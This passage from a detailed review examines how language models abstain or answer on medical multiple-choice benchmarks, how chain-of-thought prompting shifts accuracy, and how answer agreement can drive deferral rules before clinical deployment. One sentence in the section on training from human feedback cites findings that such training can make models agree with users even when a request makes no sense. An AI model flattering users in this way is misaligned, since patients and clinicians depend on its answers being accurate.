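|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 68 | 63 | 32 | 29 | 8 |
| MedQA | 62 | 52 | 38 | 39 | 9 |
| JAMA cases | 74 | 71 | 26 | 24 | 5 |

Wrong answers fell on every dataset. The figures before the addition are for direct answering, and those after it appear to be too, though the paper does not label them. If the later figures were CoT averages, the right comparison would show wrong answers rising by about 4 points on MedMCQA, falling by about 6 on MedQA and barely changing on JAMA cases, which still isn't a general increase.

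The instructions changed along with the list, because they had to tell models when each abstention option applied. A fifth option also lowers the share of wrong answers expected from random guessing, from 75 to 60 percent. Several of the small models were close to guessing, so some of the improvement may have come from answers scattered over a longer list. The averages therefore can't isolate the effect of the words "I don't know".

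The abstract's claim holds for some models in some conditions. With CoT, the wrong-answer rates of Llama 3.2 1B, two small Qwen 2.5 models and Gemma 3 4B rose by 10 to 30 points on MedMCQA and MedQA after the addition. With direct answering, the same four models gave fewer wrong answers. GPT-5.2's wrong-answer rate on JAMA cases rose by 3 points with direct answering and fell by 6 with CoT. On MedQA, it fell by 2 points with direct answering and rose by 7 with CoT. With 400 questions and no repeat runs, the smaller changes could easily be noise.

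On JAMA cases, only four of the 17 models showed the expected shift towards "I don't know". The others chose "None of the above" or a wrong answer more often than before, which violates regularity if the change is more than noise and the new instructions didn't cause it. The clearest result is that the strongest models rarely chose "I don't know". GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 1 percent of cases on every dataset and GPT-4o in fewer than 3 percent, although both were often wrong.

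### Is training from human feedback the cause?

Guo and colleagues attribute these failures to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give responses that people rate highly. Other studies have found that RLHF can make models agree with users even when a request makes no sense. Such a model might pick a listed answer because the user seems to want one. But CLEAR tested only instruction-tuned models and didn't compare any model before and after RLHF.

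In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama 3.1. Its developers first trained it on example responses, then on pairs of responses with one marked as preferred, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Abstention mostly improved over the first two stages and fell in the last. The main exception was questions that lacked a necessary fact, where abstention dropped sharply during the first stage.

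Preference training, which is closely related to RLHF, mostly helped in this model. The drop in the last stage suggests that the cause is instead rewards for definite, checkable answers. Tahermazandarani and colleagues offer the compatible explanation that models learn mainly from tasks with a correct answer and see few examples where declining is right. Neither explanation has been tested directly on medical questions with the correct answer removed, and most of AbstentionBench measures a different skill, responding in free text to flawed questions.

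Guo and colleagues also describe the deficit as an inherent bias that prompting can't easily fix, because trends held when they varied the instructions in preliminary tests. But Kim and Jung cut Gemini 3 Flash's wrong choices by more than two-thirds with one change of instruction, so an abstention rate measured with one prompt can't be treated as a fixed property of the model. Training could still contribute a bias, since every model in Kim and Jung's study still picked some wrong options.

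## Whether the changes carry over between datasets and model families

CoT answering can help a model on one set of questions and harm it on another. Statisticians call this kind of dependence an interaction. The table gives one of the largest examples in CLEAR. It shows how often, in percent, Llama 3.1 70B chose "None of the above" when that option replaced the correct answer beside three distractors.

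| Dataset | Direct | CoT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 21.6 | 44.4 | +22.8 |
| JAMA cases | 31.7 | 25.0 | −6.7 |

The two changes differ by 29.5 points, which is the size of the interaction. Their average, about +8 points, doesn't describe either dataset. With 1,200 questions per dataset, the margin of error is about 4 points for each change and 5 for their difference, so sampling noise can't explain the interaction.

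### CoT in CLEAR, by dataset and model family

Guo and colleagues found that when questions had three distractors, CoT raised accuracy in 12 of 17 models on MedQA, 10 on MedMCQA and 7 on JAMA cases, although one of those seven gains rounds to zero. The table gives the changes for individual models but omits GPT-4o, whose accuracy changed by no more than about two points on any dataset.

| Models (billions of parameters) | MedQA | MedMCQA | JAMA cases |
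|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12, 27) | +2.0, +6.8, +3.4, +7.1 | +0.8, +4.2, +3.2, +4.1 | +1.5, +2.2, −0.3, −0.7 |
| Llama 3 (1, 8, 70) | +6.6, +8.3, +3.0 | +7.3, +0.6, +2.8 | +10.2, +0.4, −3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3, 7, 72) | −2.1, +1.7, +4.9, −6.5 | −0.8, −0.8, +0.7, +2.2 | −4.2, −1.4, +1.9, +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 (4, 8, 14, 32) | +9.3, −29.8, +2.8, +5.7 | +3.4, −4.3, −1.3, −1.2 | −0.9, −19.1, −6.7, 0.0 |
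| GPT-5.2 | −11.5 | −10.0 | −13.2 |

Many of these changes are smaller than the 4-point margin of error, so the pattern within families is more convincing than any single figure. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models gained at every size on both exam sets, but their results on JAMA cases were mixed. The two Qwen families showed no such pattern.

The average changes depend heavily on Qwen 3 8B. Excluding it would raise them from +0.7 to about +2.6 points on MedQA, from +0.6 to +0.9 on MedMCQA and from −2.0 to −0.9 on JAMA cases. CoT would still look more useful on MedQA than on JAMA cases, but its typical effect on JAMA cases would be close to zero.

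With CoT, GPT-5.2 lost 10 to 13 points on all three datasets, and its error rate on MedQA rose from 7.8 to 19.3 percent. These losses are well outside the margin of error for 400 questions, which is 5 or 6 points, but the differences between them are within it. This suggests that CoT affected GPT-5.2 differently from most other models, but doesn't show that the effect varied by dataset. The cause is unclear, and errors in extracting answers can't be ruled out. Fewer than 0.001 percent of responses in CLEAR failed to parse, but that figure doesn't count responses from which the software took the wrong letter.

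CoT's average effect on abstention was largest on MedMCQA, at 8.5 points, although it hardly helped the models find a correct answer there. The effect on abstention also varied widely between models, ranging on MedQA from −25.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B to +20.3 for Qwen 3 4B.

### Is the Qwen 3 outlier real?

On MedQA, CoT lowered Qwen 3 8B's score by 29.8 percentage points but raised the scores of the three other Qwen 3 models. The results for lists of different lengths suggest a fault in the test.

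| Distractors | Random guessing | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, CoT | Abstention, direct | Abstention, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 56.5 | 61.1 | 50.2 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 68.4 | 43.8 | 49.6 | 33.0 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 63.6 | 33.8 | 47.0 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 58.2 | 28.0 | 36.7 | 20.2 |

With chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, the abstention rate at every length is almost exactly what random guessing would produce. The accuracy figures are also consistent with mostly random answers. If the recorded letter was random in some CoT responses and the rest were as accurate as direct answers, the random share would be between 70 and 79 percent at all four lengths.

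Random letters could come from unfinished responses, software that misread the responses, or a damaged copy of the model. *When are likely answers right?* found that Qwen3 models in thinking mode often reached the token limit without giving an answer, although thinking mostly improved their results on MedQA. Question length alone doesn't explain the collapse on MedQA, because JAMA cases are much longer and the drop on them was smaller.

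*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a CoT prompt on Qwen3 models over 87 clinical tasks and found nothing unusual about the 8B model. With thinking mode on, scores changed by −1.5 points for the 4B model, −2.9 for 8B, −3.1 for 14B and −6.6 for 32B. With it off, the changes were −0.1, −0.6, −2.2 and −6.5. The tasks differ from CLEAR's, but a general weakness in the 8B model's reasoning should have appeared here too. Its CLEAR result is best set aside until someone reads the responses.

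### GPT-5.2 and the added "I don't know"

Adding "I don't know" to answer options that already included "None of the above" changed GPT-5.2's share of wrong answers in opposite directions on the two datasets. With direct answering, the share fell 2 points on MedQA and rose 3 on JAMA cases. With CoT, it rose 7 points on MedQA and fell 6 on JAMA cases. These reversals could be noise if the sampling error is large enough.

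The standard error of the difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* questions, is

SE = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

With direct answering, GPT-5.2 chose wrong answers on about 26 percent of the MedQA questions and 49 percent of the JAMA cases before the addition. At those rates, the standard error with 400 questions is about 3.1 points for MedQA and 3.5 for JAMA cases. A change usually counts as significant if it exceeds two standard errors, and both direct-answering changes are smaller than one standard error. If the CoT rates were similar, the 7-point rise just passes the threshold, but the 6-point fall doesn't.

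The contrast between datasets is clearer. The two changes differ by 13 points with CoT (standard error about 4.7), but by only 5 points with direct answering, which is about one standard error. However, 17 models, three pairs of datasets and two prompting modes give 102 such contrasts, and about five would pass the threshold by chance.

A paired analysis would be more sensitive because the questions are the same before and after the addition. If 15 percent of the questions moved into or out of the wrong-answer group, the standard error would be only 1.9 points. Both CoT changes would then be distinguishable from noise, but the direct ones still would not. The rises of 10 to 30 points for four small models with CoT are too big to be noise under either calculation.

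### Broader comparisons of models and tasks

In the most tightly controlled comparison, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice datasets of general and medical questions, including MedQA. They used the same questions, temperature 0 and one procedure for extracting answers. A chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt raised average accuracy from 48.3 to 52.7 percent across eight model configurations without built-in reasoning. Across four configurations with built-in reasoning, neither CoT nor any of its variants changed accuracy by more than about half a percentage point.

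Telling a model to reason helps mainly if it wouldn't otherwise do so. *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection* found the same pattern on a clinical task. A chain-of-thought prompt significantly improved how well general models detected complications of surgery, but reasoning models gained little.

Turning on a model's built-in reasoning can have a larger effect than a prompt, though the effect also varies between models. In *ReasonLab*, it raised accuracy by 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. The GPT-5.4 result makes it less likely that GPT-5.2's losses in CLEAR occurred because OpenAI's models generally do worse when they reason. But the two results are not directly comparable, because CLEAR used a CoT prompt rather than a reasoning setting and tested a different version of the model.

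In a much broader clinical test, Wu and colleagues compared direct and CoT prompts on 95 models and reached a more negative conclusion. They used health records, case reports and online consultations to build tasks in nine languages, including diagnosis, extracting facts from notes, and summarization. CoT lowered the overall score of 82 models (86 percent), and the other 13 gained at most 2.2 points. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash (−1.6 points) and GPT-4o (−3.5) also scored lower. The researchers tested four models with five differently worded pairs of prompts, and CoT lowered the score in all 20 comparisons.

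The paper also concludes that CoT hurts stronger models less. It divides the models into five tiers by their direct-answer scores and reports that the top tier lost 5.8 percent of its score and the bottom tier 9.9 percent. In points, however, the top four tiers each lost about 2.4 to 2.6 on average, and the bottom tier lost less than 2. The percentage loss is larger for weak models because a similar or smaller drop is divided by a lower starting score. Whether CoT's effect varies with model strength can therefore depend on whether losses are measured in points or percentages.

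Some of the losses may be formatting failures. One of the study's analyses included only models that gave valid CoT responses more than 90 percent of the time, which suggests that others did not. A reviewing model also labeled 97 percent of the reasoning texts from Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model, as incomplete, compared with 0.2 percent of GPT-4o's.

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, tested fewer models but varied the conditions more systematically. They used MIRAGE (7,663 medical questions), 655 questions from Israeli specialist exams, and PubMedQA with and without the research abstract. The table gives the change from direct to CoT answering in percentage points.

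| Model | MIRAGE | Israeli exams | PubMedQA, no abstract | PubMedQA, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | −6.9 | −6.9 | −22.2 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −3.9 | −1.7 | −4.1 | +4.4 |
| MedGemma 4B | −0.6 | −0.4 | −9.2 | −16.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +3.1 | +5.5 | −3.1 | +8.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | +1.8 | +6.4 | −8.0 | +2.7 |

On MIRAGE and the Israeli exams, CoT helped the large models and tended to harm the small ones. In CLEAR, however, CoT helped the small Gemma 3 models on both MedQA and MedMCQA, which supply 71 percent of MIRAGE's questions. Since the models are the same and most of the questions come from the same sources, the disagreement probably comes from the method. The studies used different prompts, temperatures and ways of scoring answers, and CLEAR limited direct answers to one token. Because the effect of CoT on these models changed sign between the studies, it is weak evidence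 about the Gemma 3 family.

MedGemma 4B's 16.9-point loss from CoT when given the abstract seems to come from unstable reasoning. Taking the most common of five CoT answers raised its accuracy from 56.2 to 74.3 percent, slightly above its direct score of 73.1. Voting would not have helped if the model had usually reached the same wrong answer.

MedAbstain's CoT condition probably allowed no written reasoning, so its report that CoT had little effect is not evidence on whether CoT's effects carry over. *Medmarks*, which covers 61 models, found that reasoning training generally improved medical results, but not in the Ministral family.

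Reasoning can also improve one of a model's abilities while weakening another. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) inserted false but authoritative-sounding information into medical questions. Moving from no reasoning to medium reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the unaltered questions from 74.9 to 81.3 percent and lowered the success rate of the main type of misleading text from 39.6 to 36.1 percent. The same change raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on the unaltered questions by 6.6 points, but it also raised the misleading text's success rate from 37.5 to 54.0 percent.

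Further training can change how much a model gains from thinking, and the change can differ by type of test. According to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), medical training widened the advantage of thinking over non-thinking mode from 0.9 to 9.6 points on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations. On four multiple-choice tests, the same training improved the non-thinking model by 0.2 to 2.5 points and left the thinking model almost unchanged, so those tests alone would have missed most of the benefit of thinking.

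### Which differences between datasets matter?

Guo and colleagues suggest that CoT leads models to overthink MedMCQA questions, which mainly test recall, and that JAMA cases are unlike the text the models were trained on. They write in their discussion that CoT harmed most models on MedMCQA, but their results show gains for 10 of the 17. The three datasets also differ in several ways, so comparing their averages can't show which difference matters.

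Other studies give some support to the distinction between recall and reasoning. In *PersianMedQA* (2025), CoT improved two large general models by about 2 percent, with the largest gains on clinical questions. Lenz and colleagues found that thinking mode often lowered Qwen3 models' accuracy in supplying tumour codes, which depends heavily on remembering the right code. But in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026), a written CoT step helped all three tested models that had no thinking mode, both on the exam students take after their second year and on the one after their fifth.

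The length of the reasoning may also matter. Wu and colleagues sorted responses by reasoning length and found that the relative loss from CoT grew with length, from roughly 5 to 15 percent for GPT-4o. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, but scores for direct answers to the same questions fell much less, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Because the study measured the length of responses, it doesn't show that long questions cause the loss.

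A model's familiarity with questions doesn't predict the effect of CoT in any simple way. A model that remembers a question from training may not need to reason about it, which could make CoT less useful. But in CLEAR, the largest average gain in accuracy from CoT was on MedQA, which is widely available online. Cirkel and colleagues cite a finding that 99.2 percent of MedQA's test questions overlap with Dolma, a large public collection of training text. CoT also helped on the German exam questions, which are not public.

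CLEAR varied the number of answer options while keeping the rest of the question the same, and this made little difference to the effect of CoT for most models. On MedQA, for example, Gemma 3 27B gained 6.7, 6.5, 7.1 and 6.9 points from CoT with one, two, three and four distractors, respectively. So the number of options is unlikely to explain why the datasets differ.

There is better evidence that the information in the prompt matters, because experimenters can change it without changing the question. On PubMedQA, CoT lowered Gemma 3 27B's score by 3.1 points without the abstract and raised it by 8.4 points with the abstract. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula also forced models to reason for longer. When MedGemma 27B's minimum reasoning increased from 128 to 1,024 tokens, its score rose from 42.6 to 50.0 percent without the abstract but fell from 76.1 to 70.1 percent with it. One explanation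 is that a model given the evidence gains little from further reasoning and may switch from a correct answer to a wrong one.

With medical images, the effect of CoT also depends on the information the model is given. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that CoT made Qwen3-VL more accurate on general image questions but less accurate on every medical set tested. On SLAKE, one of these medical sets, CoT lowered the scores of Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3-8B and Lingshu-7B by 5 to 6 points each. When the researchers marked the relevant part of the image and added an expert description, all three models scored about the same with and without CoT. This suggests that their reasoning had gone wrong mainly because they misread the images. A fourth model, Hulu-Med-7B, still scored 10.7 points lower with CoT when given the same help.

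## What unstable answers mean for medical use

A doctor has a reason to check a model's answers when its direct and chain-ofthought answers differ. The doctor learns less from matching answers, because both may be wrong. Whether to rely on them depends on how often matching answers are right and how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### When to answer and when to defer

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one −4, and deferring to a clinician 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

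*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and deferring scores 0, the model should defer whenever its chance of being right is below 80 percent. More generally, if a wrong answer loses *c* points, the threshold is *c* / (1 + *c*), which is 50 percent when *c* is 1 and 90 percent when *c* is 9. Deferring also takes up a clinician's time. If that counts as a loss of 0.2 points, the 80 percent threshold falls to 76 percent.

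The table applies the rule to an invented example in which a model answers 100 questions in both prompting modes. When the two answers to a question differ, the table counts the direct answer.

| Questions | Number | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 78 | 22 | −10 |
| Modes agree | 70 | 63 | 7 | +35 |
| Modes disagree | 30 | 15 | 15 | −45 |

Answering every question scores −10, while answering only when the prompting modes agree scores +35. The benefit comes from the heavy penalty for errors. If the penalty were only 1 point, both policies would score 56.

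An average accuracy of 90 percent doesn't justify giving all 70 agreed answers. If ten of them concern drug doses and only six of those are right, the ten together lose 10 points. Deferring them as well would raise the total from 35 to 45.

### How often agreed answers are wrong

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer each medical question eight times, with written reasoning, and checked the questions on which all eight answers matched. MedXpertQA is a set of expert-level medical questions. The last column uses the scoring rule above.

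| Question set | Unanimous (% of questions) | Wrong (% of unanimous answers) | Score per 100 unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59 | 13.4 | +33 |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59 | 17.7 | +12 |
| MedMCQA | 55 | 22.3 | −12 |
| MedXpertQA | 29 | 79.0 | −295 |

The same model with the same deferral rule is useful on MedQA and harmful on MedMCQA, so a hospital can't take its rule from a published benchmark. It has to measure how reliable agreement is on questions like those its staff will ask.

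Larger models can also be wrong when their repeated answers match. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's repeated answers matched, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. The rate was 43 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the Claude tests covered only 48 questions. Some of these errors may be faults in the answer key.

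Asking another company's model does not provide a fully independent second opinion. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got the same 14 of 46 questions wrong, and on ten of those they chose the same wrong option. Chance would produce about five matches, given how often each model picked each letter.

Reasoning seems to make a model's errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off. On GPQA-Diamond, two wrong answers by the 8B model to the same question matched 77 percent of the time with thinking on and 65 percent with it off. The match rate was higher with thinking on in all ten comparisons of model and question set.

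Agreement between CoT answers is not necessarily less trustworthy overall, because reasoning can also reduce errors. In Ding's study, a CoT prompt lowered the error rate of GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement answers from 39 to 28 percent, which is still too high for the 80 percent threshold.

### Voting and selective answering

A system can use several answers to the same question to choose a better one or decide whether to answer at all. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's test of four option orderings on the smaller MedGemma, a majority vote was right 49.0 percent of the time, compared with an average of 45.1 percent for a single ordering.

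Voting cancels some of the errors caused by an option's position, but it doesn't determine when the system should defer. At 49 percent accuracy, answering every question would score −155 points per 100 questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend abstaining when the answers differ across orderings. The 70 percent agreement they found is an average, not the share of questions with four matching answers. They also don't report how accurate the model was at each level of agreement, so it is unknown whether their rule would bring MedGemma above the threshold.

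Shuffling the answer options is still a stricter check than repeating an identical prompt, because repetition can't reveal a preference for an option's position. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across the orderings on only 56 percent of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's did so on 35 percent.

A psychiatry study provides direct evidence for deferring on unstable answers. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025) asked three older models 150 exam questions ten times each. The table uses their percentages to estimate the results if each model gave only the answers that never varied.

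| Model | Right on first attempt | Score if it answers all 150 | Unanimous answers | Right among these | Score if it gives only these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 87 | −165 | 9 | 9 | +9 |
| GPT-4 | 126 | +30 | 119 | 113 | +89 |
| GPT-4o | 131 | +55 | 112 | 107 | +87 |

About 95 percent of the unanimous answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4o were right. Accepting only unanimous answers also made GPT-3.5 safe, but it meant deferring 141 questions. The models' stated confidence was of little use. GPT-4o rated its chance of answering correctly above 70 percent on every question, including the ones it got wrong.

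These results may not apply when a model is simply asked the same question again. To bring out inconsistency, Hanss and colleagues listed the model's earlier answers in each prompt after the first. The questions had also been available online since 2020, so the models may have seen them in training.

In selective prediction, questions are ranked by the model's confidence, a finer measure than unanimity, and the model answers only those at the top. *MedJev* (2026) ranked medical questions by the probability its model gave to the chosen answer, and accuracy generally rose as the model answered fewer of them. The size of a conformal prediction set provides similar information, since larger sets went with lower accuracy in *Do Large Language Models Know When Not to Answer in Medical QA?* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2025).

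A confidence measure that works in one prompting mode may fail in the other. Althoubi found that when Qwen3-8B gave an answer a higher probability, the answer was more likely to be right with thinking off but more likely to be wrong with thinking on.

### Testing a unanimous answer

When all the answers match, counting votes can't show whether they are right. Wang and colleagues therefore used two other checks. One compares the conclusions of the eight written explanations, on the theory that a well-founded answer will have the same justification each time. The other searches medical texts for evidence against the answer, shows that evidence to the model and asks the question again.

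Documents with counter-evidence overturned 14.0 to 26.5 percent of wrong unanimous answers, depending on the question set, and 3.3 to 5.5 percent of right ones. The effect depended on what the documents said. On MedQA, an instruction to play devil's advocate alone changed none of the 746 unanimous answers, and irrelevant documents changed only 1 percent of the wrong ones.

But most wrong answers did not change when the model was given counter-evidence. In a version of the MedQA test with a neutral instruction, the model changed about 12 of its 100 wrong answers (12.0 percent) and about 23 of its 646 right ones (3.6 percent). Deferring those 35 questions would lower the error rate only from 13.4 to about 12.4 percent.

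The full method does better by combining how many of the eight new answers matched the original choice with how well the explanations supported one another. It sets a cutoff on half of the questions, meant to keep the error rate below a chosen limit, then tests that cutoff on the other half. With a limit of 15 percent, it answered 55 percent of the unanimous MedQA questions and got 9.0 percent of them wrong.

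Whether the method is worth using depends again on the penalty for a wrong answer. The unanimous answers it held back were right about 81 percent of the time, just above the threshold for answering when the penalty is 4 points. With that penalty, giving every answer would score +33 per 100 unanimous questions, and using the method would score about +30. With a penalty of 9 points, the scores would be −34 and about +6.

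The limit on errors holds only if later questions resemble those used to set the cutoff. When Wang and colleagues pooled questions from MedQA and MMLU-Pro, they found no cutoff that met any of their error limits. A hospital would have to set its own cutoff and set it again when its mix of cases changed.

### Agreement between direct and CoT answers

The closest test of agreement between prompting modes comes from mathematics. In *Thinking with Nothinking Calibration*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran reasoning models once with thinking and once with it skipped. The models still wrote out a short solution when they skipped thinking, so these were not strictly direct answers.

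DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave the same answer in thinking and non-thinking modes on 1,182 of the 1,319 school-level word problems in GSM8K, and 96 percent of those answers were right. On the other 137, the thinking answer was right 37 percent of the time and the non-thinking answer 39 percent, so disagreement was a strong warning of error and neither mode was a safe choice. On the harder MATH-500, the thinking answer was right on 67 percent of the problems where the modes disagreed, which makes it the better choice of the two but still not accurate enough to use under the 80 percent rule.

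A system could also run the thinking mode twice and compare the results, but Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude that comparing different modes catches more errors. Their published rates divide the errors by all questions, including those on which the answers disagreed. The table instead uses their counts for the 7B model, averaged over eight trials, to calculate the error rate among matching answers and the score when the system defers the questions without matching answers.

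| Problems | Answers compared | Matching (%) | Wrong among matching (%) | Score per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Thinking twice | 88 | 5.5 | 64 |
| GSM8K | Thinking and non-thinking | 85 | 4.8 | 64 |
| MATH-500 | Thinking twice | 90 | 5.8 | 64 |
| MATH-500 | Thinking and non-thinking | 75 | 4.9 | 56 |

Agreement between different modes is slightly better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between two runs of the thinking mode, but it occurs less often. On GSM8K these two effects cancel out. On MATH-500, comparing different modes defers so many correct answers that running the thinking mode twice scores higher.

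The error rates are likely to be higher in medicine, because a question with four options has only three wrong answers, so two wrong answers match by chance more often than on an open maths problem. The MedGemma counts allow a rough estimate. Direct and CoT answers were both right on 1,511 questions and both wrong on 1,410. For 80 percent of the matching answers to be right, the two modes could choose the same wrong option on at most 378 of the 1,410, or 27 percent. Even wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options would match 33 percent of the time. If the published counts are right, agreement between the modes probably isn't enough to make this model's answers usable.

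### A test to run before deployment

A hospital or developer can measure all of this on its own questions. The test below runs five versions of each question in both prompting modes and repeats each combination five times. For 1,000 questions, that takes 50,000 model calls (1,000 × 5 × 2 × 5).

| Correct option | Abstention option | What the version measures |
|---|---|---|
| Present | None | Accuracy, and flips between the modes |
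| Present | "None of the above" | How often the model rejects a list that contains the answer |
| Present | "I don't know" | How often it abstains on questions it can otherwise answer |
| Removed | "None of the above" | How often it recognises that every listed answer is wrong |
| Removed | "I don't know" | How often it picks a distractor when it can only admit ignorance |

The prompt has to explain when each abstention option applies, and the option should come last in every list. The software should compare the content of answers instead of their letters. A clinician needs to check the questions from which the correct answer has been removed.

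Five runs in each mode give ten pairs of answers within each mode and 25 pairs across the two. Over the whole question set, that is enough to estimate how much of the flip rate is ordinary variation and how much comes from the change of mode. The testers can then choose a deferral rule on half of the questions and measure how well it works on the other half, since a rule tested on the same questions used to choose it will look better than it is.

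The results need to include:

- the exact model version, date, prompts, temperature and token limit;
- accuracy for each version and mode, with the number of answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right;
- the flip rate between modes, next to each mode's disagreement with itself;
- the share of questions answered under the deferral rule, and the share of those answers that were right;
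- the abstention rate with the correct option present and with it removed;
- the number of unreadable responses, and the result of a manual check for misread ones;
- the severity of the wrong answers.

A single penalty of −4 doesn't account for how severe an error is. MedGemma's recorded CoT choices included neostigmine for organophosphate poisoning and allopurinol for an acute attack of gout, both of which could harm the patient. An average score could hide a few such answers among many harmless mistakes. Even if none of 1,000 answers is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

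The test should use the settings that clinicians will use, and the testers should repeat it whenever the model or its prompt changes.

### From exam questions to patient care

Published clinical studies rarely report the details needed to judge whether a model's answers are stable. Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies of language models in tumour boards, the meetings where specialists agree on cancer patients' treatment. Only nine repeated identical queries, three fully reported settings such as temperature, and four separated minor disagreements from clinically significant ones.

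Results from repeat tests varied widely. In a study of 362 breast cancer patients, only 32 percent of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent across identical queries. In a study of head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. The two studies used different patients and tasks, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the models.

A model can also give the same unsuitable advice every time. Konzmann and colleagues describe a study of brain tumours in which ChatGPT-4 matched the experts on clear cases but recommended too much treatment in borderline ones. Repeating the question would not expose such a bias. Across the breast cancer studies, agreement with the specialists ranged from 16 to 94 percent, depending on the model, the prompt and the quality of the study. In 14 of the 31 studies, the raters knew which recommendations came from the model, and this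 could have influenced their judgement.

An exam question also supplies all the facts at once, while a doctor has to decide when there is enough information to diagnose. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) simulated that decision by revealing evidence in steps and letting the model wait or answer. With thinking on, seven models gave a final diagnosis too early in 94.1 to 99.7 percent of cases. A model that diagnoses too early could still pass a test of answer consistency.

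Members of the public have the further difficulty of deciding what to tell the model and how to interpret its reply. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 people on ten medical scenarios. Tested alone, the three models identified a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People who used those models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, no better than a control group that chose its own sources. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

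Having a doctor check the answers reduces the risk but does not remove it. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. A deferral rule therefore protects doctors as well as patients, because a withheld suggestion can't mislead them.

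### Legal requirements

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The article sets no maximum flip rate. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

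The US Food and Drug Administration regulates some medical software as a device. The law exempts certain decision-support tools for health professionals if the user can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The agency's draft guidance on repeatability and reproducibility, which Shyr and colleagues used, does not bind manufacturers.

Konzmann and colleagues say the regulatory pathway for language models in clinical decision support is undefined in both places, and they call for minimum standards of reproducibility. Until regulators set those standards, hospitals and developers have to decide for themselves how much inconsistency is acceptable.
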